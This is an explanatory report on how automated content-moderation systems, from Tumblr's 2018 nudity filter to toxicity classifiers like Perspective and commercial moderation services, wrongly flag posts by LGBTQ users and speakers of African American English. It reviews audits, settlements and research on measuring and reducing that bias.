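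In *Why Tumblr's ban on adult content is bad for LGBTQ youth*, Duguay (2018) explains why LGBTQ young people used the site. They could write under pseudonyms and find one another through hashtags. A large Australian survey found that they used Tumblr much more often than the rest of the population, and many said posts there had helped them understand and accept themselves. The researcher Alexander Cho found that queer young people of colour preferred Tumblr to Facebook for intimate posts because Facebook felt public by default. Users shared pornography on Tumblr, but they also flirted, gave advice on coming out and helped each other deal with homophobia.

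In 2017, before the adult-content ban, Tumblr introduced Safe Mode, which hid sensitive posts and which users under 18 could not turn off. BuzzFeed News reported in *Tumblr's New Update Accidentally Blocked LGBT Content And People Are Pissed* that the filter blocked a lot of LGBTQ content while letting through many pornographic posts. BetaNews reported that Tumblr had been treating every post from an explicit blog as sensitive. The company apologised and promised to consider posts individually. Doing that across the site would require a way to identify explicit posts.

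### The ban of December 2018

Tumblr's app disappeared from Apple's App Store in November 2018, after an audit found child sexual abuse images on the site, according to Quartz's *Tumblr is banning porn and other adult content*. On 3 December Tumblr announced that it would ban adult content starting on 17 December. Jeff D'Onofrio, the chief executive, wrote that nobody should confuse the new policy with the existing ban on images of child abuse. He argued that more people would feel comfortable expressing themselves on a site without adult content, and that those who wanted it could find plenty elsewhere.

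Critics suspected other motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought the loss of the Apple listing had played a large part, but noted that Indonesia had also blocked Tumblr over pornography that year. The researcher Katrin Tiidenberg guessed that the company wanted to sell more advertising. Tumblr did not confirm any of these explanations. EFF also acknowledged that the new policy largely matched those of Facebook, Microsoft and YouTube.

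The rule covered photographs, videos and GIFs (short looping clips) that showed "real-life human genitals or female-presenting nipples". It also covered any depiction of a sex act, including in an illustration. There were several exceptions:

- female-presenting nipples in connection with breastfeeding, birth or health, including mastectomy and gender confirmation surgery;
- nudity in political or newsworthy posts;
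- nudity in art, such as sculptures and illustrations;
- written erotica.

Tumblr's ban allowed a drawing of a naked couple but not one of the same couple having sex. Tumblr treated an illustration as a photograph if it was realistic enough to be mistaken for one.

These exceptions required judgements about art, politics and medicine, but Tumblr relied on software to find the posts, while people trained and checked it. D'Onofrio admitted that separating adult content from "a political protest with nudity or the statue of David" was hard at scale. "We know there will be mistakes," he wrote. Tumblr emailed the owners of flagged posts, who could appeal. At first they had until 17 December to do so, according to The Verge's *Tumblr is already flagging innocent posts as porn* (2018). That gave users two weeks to check posts that could go back years.

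### What the rule removed

Even software that made no mistakes would have removed sexual photographs, films of queer couples and erotic drawings that LGBTQ users had made for one another. D'Onofrio answered that other sites offered such material, an argument that had some force for people who only wanted pornography. Duguay replied that many pornography sites were not designed with diverse sexual and gender identities in mind, and that even the LGBTQ-friendly ones lacked Tumblr's communities, where young people could discuss what they saw with others like them.

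The ban applied to adults too, so the objection that teenagers should not see this material at all does not fully answer Duguay. An 18-year-old lost the same access as a 14-year-old. Tumblr could have kept adult blogs behind its existing markers, or hidden them by default. Either would have given some protection to the 28% who came across pornography by accident, while restricting access less for those who were looking for it. These measures might not have satisfied Apple, if Apple was the reason for the ban.

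Duguay wrote the article ten days before enforcement began, so its account of harm is a forecast based on earlier research into how people used Tumblr. It gives good reason to think LGBTQ users had more to lose than most. It can't show how many of them left, or whether they found similar communities elsewhere.

In *The demise of #NSFW*, Sybert (2021) examined 238 Tumblr posts to see how users responded once the ban was public. Users fought the ban by restating what they thought the community stood for, and some questioned whether the owners had any right to govern it. The study is useful evidence that people experienced the ban as an attack on the site's purpose as well as a loss of pictures. But 238 posts about a dispute can't show what share of users objected, and the sample would miss people who left without saying anything.

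### What the classifier got wrong

The software's mistakes were a separate harm because they affected posts that Tumblr had promised to allow. They began to appear on the day of the announcement. The next day, Griffin (2018) reported in *Tumblr ban on pornography ban flags vast number of posts across site* that the software had flagged vases and mannequins, and that several users had seen it flag Tumblr's own posts. EFF's list included Pomeranian puppies, raw chicken and selfies of fully dressed people.

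The filter flagged posts on law professor Sarah Burstein's blog about new design patents, including pictures of a heart-shaped necklace, a tyre, a coat hanger, a pair of troll socks and an inflatable flamingo. Almost all were black-and-white line drawings, according to EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*. These errors are consistent with a network trained mostly on photographs scoring drawings unreliably, but Tumblr did not disclose enough about its system to confirm this. The filter also flagged examples of acceptable content that Tumblr had provided.

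Some of the flagged posts concerned LGBTQ people. EFF mentions a video-game character on a pride flag, a selfie with the word "lesbian" and a post about a relative's death from AIDS. But the software also flagged puppies and patents, which is evidence against the idea that it was reacting to LGBTQ subjects. A filter that makes mistakes on all kinds of posts will make some on LGBTQ posts. The software might have flagged the selfie because of the word, because of the skin in the picture, or for no reason that a person would recognise.

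Neither Tumblr nor any outside researcher has published the classifier's error rate by group. The classifier could still plausibly have burdened LGBTQ users more, even if it gave each picture the same score regardless of who posted it. In a hypothetical example, it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable pictures that show a lot of skin but only 0.5% of other acceptable pictures. If pictures showing a lot of skin make up 20% of one group's acceptable pictures and 2% of another's, the first group's false positive rate is 1.4% and the second's is about 0.6%. People who documented a gender transition, or belonged to the body-positive communities that EFF describes, may well have posted such pictures more often than other users, but nobody has measured the real figures.

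The day after enforcement began, The Week's *Tumblr apologises as 'lazy' porn ban comes into effect* reported that the company had apologised for the disappearance of innocuous posts, including pictures of turtles, dogs and dolls. Tumblr had evidently not fixed the system despite two weeks of public ridicule.

### The New York settlement

New York City's Commission on Human Rights opened an investigation in December 2018, after reports that the ban would harm Tumblr's LGBTQ users most. City law bars businesses from discriminating by sexual orientation or gender identity. Alberto Rodriguez, a lawyer for the Commission, said the law did not require proof of intent, so the Commission could object to the ban's effects without showing that Tumblr had meant to single out LGBTQ people.

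The case ended in a settlement, signed in January 2022, without a formal complaint. Automattic had bought Tumblr from Verizon in 2019. Robertson reports in *Tumblr is settling with NYC's human rights agency over alleged porn ban bias* that Rodriguez called the sale a turning point in the investigation. Automattic had already added more human oversight and was trying to win back LGBTQ users who had left.

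Tumblr agreed to hire an expert in both image classification and sexual orientation and gender identity issues within 180 days. According to the New York City Commission on Human Rights' *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2022), the expert would examine the classifier for bias and decide how to correct it, and Tumblr would make the corrections and report their effects to the Commission. The expert would also train the engineers and reviewers who worked on the system. Other staff and contractors would receive training on the city's law and on unconscious bias.

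The settlement also let users who appealed a decision explain in writing why it was wrong. Tumblr had to search these explanations for signs of bias, then use the images concerned to retrain both its classifier and its reviewers. This was a sensible way to find the errors that matter most to a group, because a user can point out that a picture shows a surgical scar or a trans man's chest, which a classifier may be unable to recognise.

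Tumblr also had to re-examine about 3,000 old cases in which users had appealed successfully. Tumblr had admitted that all of these were mistakes, so an unusually large share of LGBTQ posts among them would have been a warning sign of bias. It would not have proved bias, because successful appeals alone can't give a false positive rate, and the 3,000 cases left out users whose appeals Tumblr had wrongly rejected.

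The old cases may also have had little relevance to the software Tumblr was using by then. The company said it had replaced the classifier since the sale, and the agreement described the new one as able to "more accurately classify images and data", according to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*. People now made the final decision on appeals. Better overall accuracy would not guarantee equal accuracy for LGBTQ users, so the expert's examination still mattered.

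The Commission's annual report gives the terms of the settlement but no results, and neither the Commission nor Tumblr seems to have published what the expert or the review of appeals found. The Commission also did not disclose the evidence behind its allegation. Tumblr's agreement to settle doesn't show that the classifier was biased, since a small company that wanted to repair its reputation had reasons to settle either way. No court decided whether the city could have enforced its law against a platform's moderation choices, which US law protects strongly.

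### Tumblr's filters since the settlement

In September 2022 Tumblr introduced community labels, which let users mark their own posts as "mature" or as containing sexual themes. The Verge reported that the site blurs or hides these posts depending on a viewer's settings, and hides them from anyone whose stated age is under 18. In November 2022 Tumblr allowed nudity again but still barred images of explicit sex.

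A wrongly applied label does less damage than a wrongly applied ban, but it still reduces a post's audience considerably. In 2023 outside contractors wrongly put mature and sexual labels on trans-related posts. After users complained, the company took away the contractors' power to apply labels. Several trans employees of Tumblr and Automattic described the episode in a joint statement the following year, during a public dispute between Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, and a trans user whose account Tumblr had suspended. The employees also promised to review which tags popular with trans users Tumblr was still blocking. The contractors made the same kind of mistake without a classifier, which suggests that human review would not have solved the problems of 2018.

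In June 2025, users complained that Tumblr was marking ordinary posts as mature, and software was apparently at fault. Fewer people saw the flagged posts because many users' settings hid mature content by default, according to *Tumblr's content-filtering systems have been falsely flagging posts as 'mature'* (Perez, 2025). All Global News' *Tumblr AI False Flags* reports that Tumblr had been testing an extra layer of moderation for its labels and acknowledged the "incorrect classification issues".

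A more serious failure followed in March 2026, when an automated system terminated dozens of accounts in a single afternoon, many without giving a specific reason. In *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026), users said the bans seemed to fall disproportionately on trans women. Automattic confirmed that the system had wrongly flagged several users, "including, but not limited to, members of the trans community". The company restored their accounts, apologised and switched the system off while it worked on improvements.

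Chenda Ngak, Automattic's head of communications, said the total was "sub-200" accounts and that there was no evidence that trans users were disproportionately among them. She also denied some users' suspicion that Tumblr was punishing them for criticising a recent change to reblogging. The company said only that the system was meant to stop people who spread harm, so it may have been unrelated to nudity.

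Automattic didn't explain how it had looked for a disproportion, and it may not know which of its users are trans. With so few accounts, the check would not be difficult. If, hypothetically, trans women made up 2% of active users, chance alone would put about four of them among 200 banned accounts, and 20 would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. An outside reviewer would need the list of banned accounts and a reasonable estimate of trans women's actual share of users. Without these, both the users' impression and the company's denial are difficult to assess. Trans women who know one another online would hear about each other's bans first, and might overestimate their share of the total.

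### Rules that sort bodies by sex

Tumblr's phrase "female-presenting nipples" drew ridicule in 2018, but Meta has faced the same difficulty, even with longer rules. The Oversight Board examined this problem in its 2023 decision on a US couple, both transgender and non-binary, whose bare-chested photographs Instagram had removed.

Meta's rule applied to "female nipples", so moderators first had to decide whether a chest was female. If the context was unclear and the person looked female, they were to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule. They then had to consider the person's gender identity, because Meta allowed nipples in an explicitly non-binary or female-to-male transgender context. It still prohibited showing the nipples of a trans woman who had had breast augmentation, unless there was scarring over them. Meta had at least 18 further pieces of internal guidance on nipples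 and the exceptions.

The Board pointed out that the same image could break the rule if a cisgender woman (a woman who was assigned female at birth) posted it, but comply if the person posting it identified as non-binary. A classifier that receives only the image can't apply such a rule correctly, however much training it has, because the rule depends on the person's identity, which might be stated in the caption or nowhere at all.

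In the couple's case, Meta's nudity classifier also failed at an easier task, twice sending the second photograph for human review even though hands covered the nipples. Moderators cleared the post after the classifier's first flag but removed it after the second, citing the rule on sexual solicitation.

The Board cited some figures to suggest that such errors were common. Between April and June 2022, Instagram restored 21% of the posts whose owners appealed a removal for nudity. An academic study had found that up to 22% of the removed images of women's bodies it examined were apparent false positives. Neither figure is a false positive rate, and neither separates LGBTQ users from others.

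Board members disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted a nudity rule that did not distinguish by sex or gender. Others accepted the principle but doubted that Meta could control intimate images shared without consent under such a rule, and a third group thought that human rights law did not require one and that it might cause other harms. The sceptics' concern about intimate images was serious, since women make up 90% of the victims of this abuse, according to surveys cited by a UN expert. Allowing all bare chests would make such images harder to catch by looking for nudity alone, but few people want a ban that would also remove men's holiday photographs. The Board suggested that Meta could use warning screens and age limits more often instead of removing posts, and strengthen its separate policy on non-consensual images.

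Participants in a small workshop reached a similar conclusion from the users' perspective. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked four queer people with technical backgrounds in AI to spend 30 minutes on an invented scenario in which a model removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. The participants thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit" before any training, because that determined whose norms the model would enforce. They also worried that creators who could not see the definition would censor themselves, and they wanted communities to be able to report wrong flags. The exercise tested no real system, and four people are too few to represent queer users generally. The organisers acknowledge that the worksheets may have steered participants towards particular answers.

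Self-censorship of this kind does happen. ACON, an Australian HIV organisation, told the Oversight Board that Meta had removed its prevention messages as sexual solicitation, and that it now chose words to avoid removal rather than to suit its audience. A researcher told the Board that nine of the twelve sexual health organisations she had interviewed said Meta's moderation had affected them badly. These accounts do not establish whether software or people made the decisions.

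The Board asked Meta to study the effects on human rights and then write clear nudity criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender. By June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed this request as implemented "in part" and complete, so the company plans no further updates on it. The Board had predicted in 2023 that the list of exceptions would keep growing. In 2025 it asked Meta to publish another exception, which allows some images of bare-chested Indigenous women. A year later, Meta was still assessing whether it could publish it.

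## Toxicity classifiers that scored identity words as abuse

Toxicity classifiers score text for rudeness and abuse. Outsiders know much more about their mistakes than about those of Tumblr's nudity detector, because Jigsaw released data from its research and anyone could type a sentence into a demonstration of Perspective API and see the score.

Users found that harmless sentences got high scores if they named certain groups. Jigsaw had already checked its annotators' labels for accuracy, and the model had performed well on the test data, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*. Vasserman, in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides about Jigsaw's work, gave three examples from a model trained without any correction:

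- "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82.
- "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52.
- "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

A website that deleted every comment above 0.8 would have deleted the festival announcement.

### How "gay" became a warning sign

Dixon and colleagues on the Jigsaw team behind Perspective traced the error to the training data. About 640 of the 127,820 Wikipedia comments they used contained "gay". Assuming 9.6% of all the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, roughly 370 of those 640 (58%) were toxic.

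Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the labels, and by these figures "gay" was nearly 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. In a long comment, other words can outweigh this signal, but "I am a gay man" has no other informative words. Early versions of the classifier scored that sentence unreasonably high. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so the sentence's length may have raised its score too.

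The same calculation for other identity terms gives very different results:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
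| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The estimates for the rarest words are rough, since "transgender" appeared in only about 25 comments. Google says that most of the comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the table, that seems true only of "gay", though Google may have been describing different training data.

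Google also says the toxic labels were correct, so more careful annotators would not have prevented the error.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text to the training data without changing the existing labels. They took 4,620 samples from Wikipedia articles, enough to lower the toxic share of texts containing each of the most skewed words to the overall level, and balanced short and long texts separately. They assumed that encyclopaedia articles are not toxic, and a check of 1,000 samples confirmed this for 99.5%. Lowering the toxic share for "gay" from 58% to 9.6% would alone take roughly 3,200 harmless samples, so much of the new text probably contained that word.

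The researchers compared this repaired classifier with the original and with a control. They added 4,620 random samples from Wikipedia articles to the control's training data to test whether any extra text would have helped. They trained each version ten times because chance affects the results.

They then ran all three versions on their 77,000 template sentences. For each version, they chose the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. To measure how much a version's error rates varied between terms, they added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negatives.

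| Version | Sum of false positive gaps | Sum of false negative gaps | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random text added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Targeted text added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The sums are too large to come from a single run, which could not total more than 51 because there were only 51 identity terms and no gap can exceed 1. The figures appear to pool all ten runs, and their ratio is more meaningful than their size. The targeted text reduced the unevenness in false positives by 29%, while the random text did not reduce it.

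If the totals do pool ten runs, adding less than 4% to the training data cut the average gap for a term from about 15 percentage points to about 10, leaving about two-thirds of the disparity in place. The change barely reduced general performance, and false negatives became slightly more even across the terms.

### What AUC measures

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one has an AUC of 1. The original classifier's 0.960 means it ordered 96% of such pairs correctly. AUC does not depend on a threshold, which is useful because each website sets its own.

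A classifier can have a high overall AUC and still make serious errors on comments that contain a rare word. By the estimate above, only about 0.23% of harmless comments contained "gay". If the classifier had ranked all of those comments above every toxic one, its AUC would have fallen by at most 0.0023. This helps explain how a model could do well on Jigsaw's test data and still fail on "I am a gay man".

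Calculating a separate AUC for each group does not solve the problem. Suppose harmless comments about gay people all score 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while other harmless comments score 0.1 and other toxic ones 0.5. The classifier ranks the comments perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1. Yet any threshold low enough to catch the other toxic comments will also catch every harmless comment about gay people.

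Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore compared comments across groups. Besides the AUC within a group, they calculated two others:

- The first compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about anything else. A low value warns of false positives.
- The second compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about anything else. A low value warns of false negatives.

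Another measure of bias was how often a harmless comment about an identity group scored as more toxic than a harmless comment about something else. Without bias, this would happen half the time. The measure can show that a classifier scores harmless comments about a group too high, even when they still rank below real abuse.

The team applied these measures to the first and sixth public versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Jigsaw had built the sixth using the repair described above. The table shows some of the results for harmless template sentences, converted to percentages.

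| Word in the harmless sentence | Scored below a toxic sentence without the word (first → sixth version) | Scored above a harmless sentence without the word (first → sixth version) |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 43% → 91% | 100% → 95% |
| gay | 57% → 84% | 98% → 97% |
| lesbian | 67% → 98% | 97% → 91% |
| transgender | 93% → 99% | 91% → 82% |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The sixth version largely corrected this, but a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than almost every other harmless sentence. A website with a high threshold might never notice the remaining bias, but one that used a low threshold or ranked comments by score could still put comments about gay people at a disadvantage.

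### Results on real comments

Template sentences contain only the words researchers thought to list, and few people write like that. Borkan and colleagues therefore collected 1.8 million online forum comments and paid crowd workers to label them for toxicity. For 450,000 comments, workers also recorded which groups the comment mentioned. This captured phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss.

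About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier may reasonably give these comments higher scores on average. The evidence of bias comes from comparing harmless comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people with other harmless comments.

Bias was worse in the real comments than in the templates, though the worst-affected groups were mostly the same in both. In the first version of the model, scores for harmless and toxic short comments about gay and lesbian people overlapped almost completely. The sixth version separated them better, but the two versions performed similarly across comments of all lengths, perhaps because Jigsaw had added most of its extra text to the short examples. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among short comments, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those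 groups.

These findings are easier to believe because they come from the company that built the model and reflect fairly poorly on its own fix. Vasserman also described the results on real data as "mixed". Jigsaw released the comments and held a public competition to reduce the bias, and more than 3,000 teams entered.

Classifiers can wrongly flag template sentences far more often than real comments. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, trained a newer kind of classifier on the Wikipedia comments. It flagged nearly 100% of the harmless template sentences containing "homosexual", but only 8.2% of the harmless real comments containing the word. Real comments are usually longer and give the classifier more context.

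The 8.2% figure is uncertain because the test set probably had only about 40 such comments. Even so, templates are better for finding which words a filter misjudges and checking whether a fix worked than for estimating how many real posts the filter would remove.

### Why deleting the words did not help

Panda and colleagues at Oracle Labs tried to stop a classifier from relying too much on words like "gay" by removing them from its training text. They replaced every identity term in the Wikipedia comments with a blank, then used the comments to train BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text, to detect toxicity. Its average false positive rate on the template sentences was 7.69%, slightly higher than the 7.31% when they left the words in.

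The likely reason is that BERT already associated "gay" with the words that often appear near it, because its original training consists largely of predicting hidden words from their neighbours. In the Wikipedia comments, the words near "gay" included "homophobia" and "sexuality" as well as obscenities. When the researchers blanked out "gay", BERT could still learn to associate these nearby words with toxicity, and this association extended to "gay" in test sentences. Earlier research had found that deletion does work on models without this general training, which start with no such associations.

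To find the companion words, the researchers calculated how much more often two words appeared together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here *p(x, y)* is the probability that both words appear in the same text. The score is zero if the words are unrelated and positive if they tend to appear together. The team adjusted the scores to a standard scale, then blanked out the identity terms and every word whose score passed a cut-off.

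This reduced the average false positive rate on the templates from 7.31% to 1.81%. For "gay", the rate fell from nearly 100% to either 18% or 38% (the paper inconsistently reports both). On real comments, the average rate across identity groups fell from 3.55% to 1.69%, while overall accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.1%. The method still misses words that can stand in for an identity term but rarely appear beside it.

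Associations between words may also explain why Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing "bisexual", even though the word was rare in the toxic Wikipedia comments. A harmless template sentence containing it scored as more toxic than other harmless sentences about 85% of the time in the first version and 91% in the sixth. The model may have treated the word like "homosexual". If so, balancing the data one word at a time could miss words that look harmless in the training data.

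### Audits of commercial services

Many websites buy moderation scores from a technology company instead of building their own classifier. The problem with identity terms had been public for years when two groups of researchers audited these services. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. The services may have changed since the tests.

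The researchers used four collections of text that other teams had labelled, with equal amounts of hateful and acceptable text. The table shows results for two of them. Civil Comments contains real comments from news sites and similar forums, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Service | Acceptable Civil Comments flagged | Hateful Civil Comments missed | Acceptable ToxiGen statements flagged |
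|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% |

Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw published that collection. On HateXplain, a collection of short and often crude posts, Perspective flagged 42.3% of the acceptable text, and no service flagged less than 41%. A service's false positive rate depends on what people write on the customer's site and on the threshold the customer chooses.

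Google's results were extreme for some groups. Its service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 acceptable ones. A filter this cautious might be useful if people review everything it flags, but it would remove many acceptable posts if a website deleted flagged posts automatically. Google warns customers in its documentation not to rely on the scores for accuracy and leaves them to choose and test their own thresholds.

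To isolate the effect of identity terms, the researchers swapped words in 34 pairs of sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". LGBTQ terms raised scores in every service and had the strongest effect overall, though terms for Muslims and Jews had the strongest effect in Amazon's service. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, enough to lift a comment from 0.6 to 0.84. Terms for Latino people often lowered scores compared with "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

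The researchers also read a sample of 928 texts that the services appeared to have flagged wrongly. They estimated how much each word contributed to the score by hiding different words. Neutral statements that only mentioned a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's errors, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Other errors involved dialect, reclaimed slurs and people arguing against hate.

But the readers judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%, so the published rates probably overstate how often some services flag acceptable text.

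Because the services relied on identity terms, they also often missed hateful statements that avoided the usual names for a group or used positive words such as "lucky" and "health". Perspective flagged very few of the acceptable statements in ToxiGen, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones.

### Filters for AI-written text

AI companies use similar services to screen what their own models write. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective, the services from Google and OpenAI, and two language models that receive a written moderation policy: Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama Guard.

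The audit covered about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones related to AI writing. Many of the longer texts were plot summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers treated a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers, which spared them the cost of labelling it themselves. They then calculated a ratio for each of nine identity groups:

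speech suppression = group's false positive rate ÷ overall false positive rate

A value of 2 means a service wrongly flagged text about the group at twice the overall rate. For services that return scores instead of decisions, the comparison used the median scores of acceptable texts.

Perspective came closest to treating groups equally. Its worst result was for short texts with LGBT content, which it wrongly flagged at 1.58 times the overall rate. The other services' worst ratios, across both short and longer texts, ranged from 2.3 to about 5. Some of the highest ratios were for majority groups. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged longer texts about men at 5.05 times the overall rate, and Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of them. Violent plots were a common cause of false positives in the longer texts, so the results for men may reflect the plots of films about men more than any reaction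 to the word "men".

A statistical analysis of the acceptable texts partly addresses this problem by holding constant a text's length, the kind of collection it came from, whether the researchers had identified its group through a slur or slang term, and which other groups it concerned. LGBT content had about 1.7 times the odds of a wrongful flag from OpenAI's service and twice the odds from Llama Guard, while Claude showed no significant difference. Content about non-Christian religions had three to five and a half times the odds across the same three systems. The analysis could not fully control for subject matter, which may account for some of these gaps.

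Proebsting and colleagues also ran the template sentences from Jigsaw's original research. OpenAI had trained its service on similar sentences, and the service wrongly flagged almost none of those about women, Christians or disabled people. Its ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for terms for straight people. Perspective's ratio for LGBT terms was 3.6, but that figure compares scores. If the typical harmless sentence scores 0.05, a sentence with 3.6 times that score gets 0.18, which is too low to be flagged at almost any threshold.

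The categories the services assigned to their flags help explain the pattern. The services tended to flag disability-related content as self-harm and content about non-Christian religions as hate. They flagged content about both gay and straight people as sexual, much as school filters and YouTube's rules had categorized sexual orientation under sex.

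## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

A classifier can also penalise a group by reacting to how its members write, even when the text never names the group. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing in AAE, and its speakers do not hear the second as toxic. A friendly greeting went from 7% to 90% with the n-word, which many Black Americans use as a reclaimed slur. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) introduced the problem with these examples in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, then looked for its cause in the tweets that researchers use to train classifiers.

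### Inferring dialect from words

Twitter accounts do not usually state the author's race or dialect, so researchers estimate dialect from vocabulary. Sap and colleagues used a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained on about 60 million tweets with locations attached. The model learned which words are typical of areas where many Black people live by combining the words in the tweets with census figures on race for the places they came from. It estimates the probability that a new tweet is in AAE or "white-aligned" English.

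The team applied this model to two public datasets. The Davidson dataset, published by Thomas Davidson and others in 2017, contains 24,783 tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from Antigoni-Maria Founta and others, has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

In the Davidson dataset, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with "abusive" in the Founta dataset was 0.35. "Hate speech" in the Davidson dataset had a very slight negative correlation (−0.06), so the annotators tended to mark AAE tweets as offensive but not as hateful.

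### The gap per 1,000 tweets

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the Davidson dataset mislabelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned ones. They also ran both classifiers on two much larger collections without toxicity labels: 56 million tweets sorted by inferred dialect, and 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people.

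The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 tweets. The last four rows use the average probability that the classifier gave each label.

| Tweets tested | Classifier's label | AAE or Black authors | White-aligned or white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset, not offensive according to annotators | Offensive | 463 | 90 | 5.1 |
| Founta dataset, not abusive according to annotators | Abusive | 260 | 45 | 5.8 |
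| General tweets, by inferred dialect | Offensive | 387 | 185 | 2.1 |
| General tweets, by inferred dialect | Abusive | 246 | 114 | 2.2 |
| General tweets, by self-reported race | Offensive | 200 | 135 | 1.5 |
| General tweets, by self-reported race | Abusive | 108 | 74 | 1.5 |

The gap is smaller for self-reported race because many Black Americans do not use AAE in every tweet, or at all.

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The Davidson classifier matched the annotators' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it seemed to serve AAE speakers better. Annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets as offensive, so a classifier could score well on them by labelling nearly everything offensive.

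That imbalance also makes the 46.3% figure less reliable. Halevy, Harris and colleagues found that 98% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset were labelled hateful or offensive, against 80% of the tweets in standard English (*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, 2021). Their own test portion had 502 AAE tweets, of which only about 13 were harmless. Sap and colleagues held back a somewhat larger share for testing, but their figure probably rests on a few dozen tweets at most. Some of those may have been labelled hate speech, which also counts as "not offensive" when a dataset has three labels. The ratios of 1.5 to 2.2 in the larger collections are a more reliable guide to the size of the gap.

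The team also found that Perspective's own scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 general tweets. In the survey participants' tweets, the scores correlated with being African American at 0.04. Perspective's bias was therefore much easier to find in datasets full of insults than in everyday tweets.

### Telling annotators about dialect

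To test whether the labels were part of the problem, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They hired three separate groups of online workers and collected five ratings of each tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Workers rated whether the tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes" (scored as 0, 0.5 and 1).

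For AAE tweets, the mean rating of offensiveness to anyone was 0.55 among workers who saw only the text. It was 0.44 both among workers who were told the dialect and among those who were told the author's likely race. The share of "yes" answers was 42.5% with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the likely race. Ratings of personal offence fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when workers knew the likely race, but knowing the dialect made no statistically significant difference.

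The tweets were the same in every group, so some of the "offensive" labels in the training data come from how annotators read AAE when they know nothing about the speaker.

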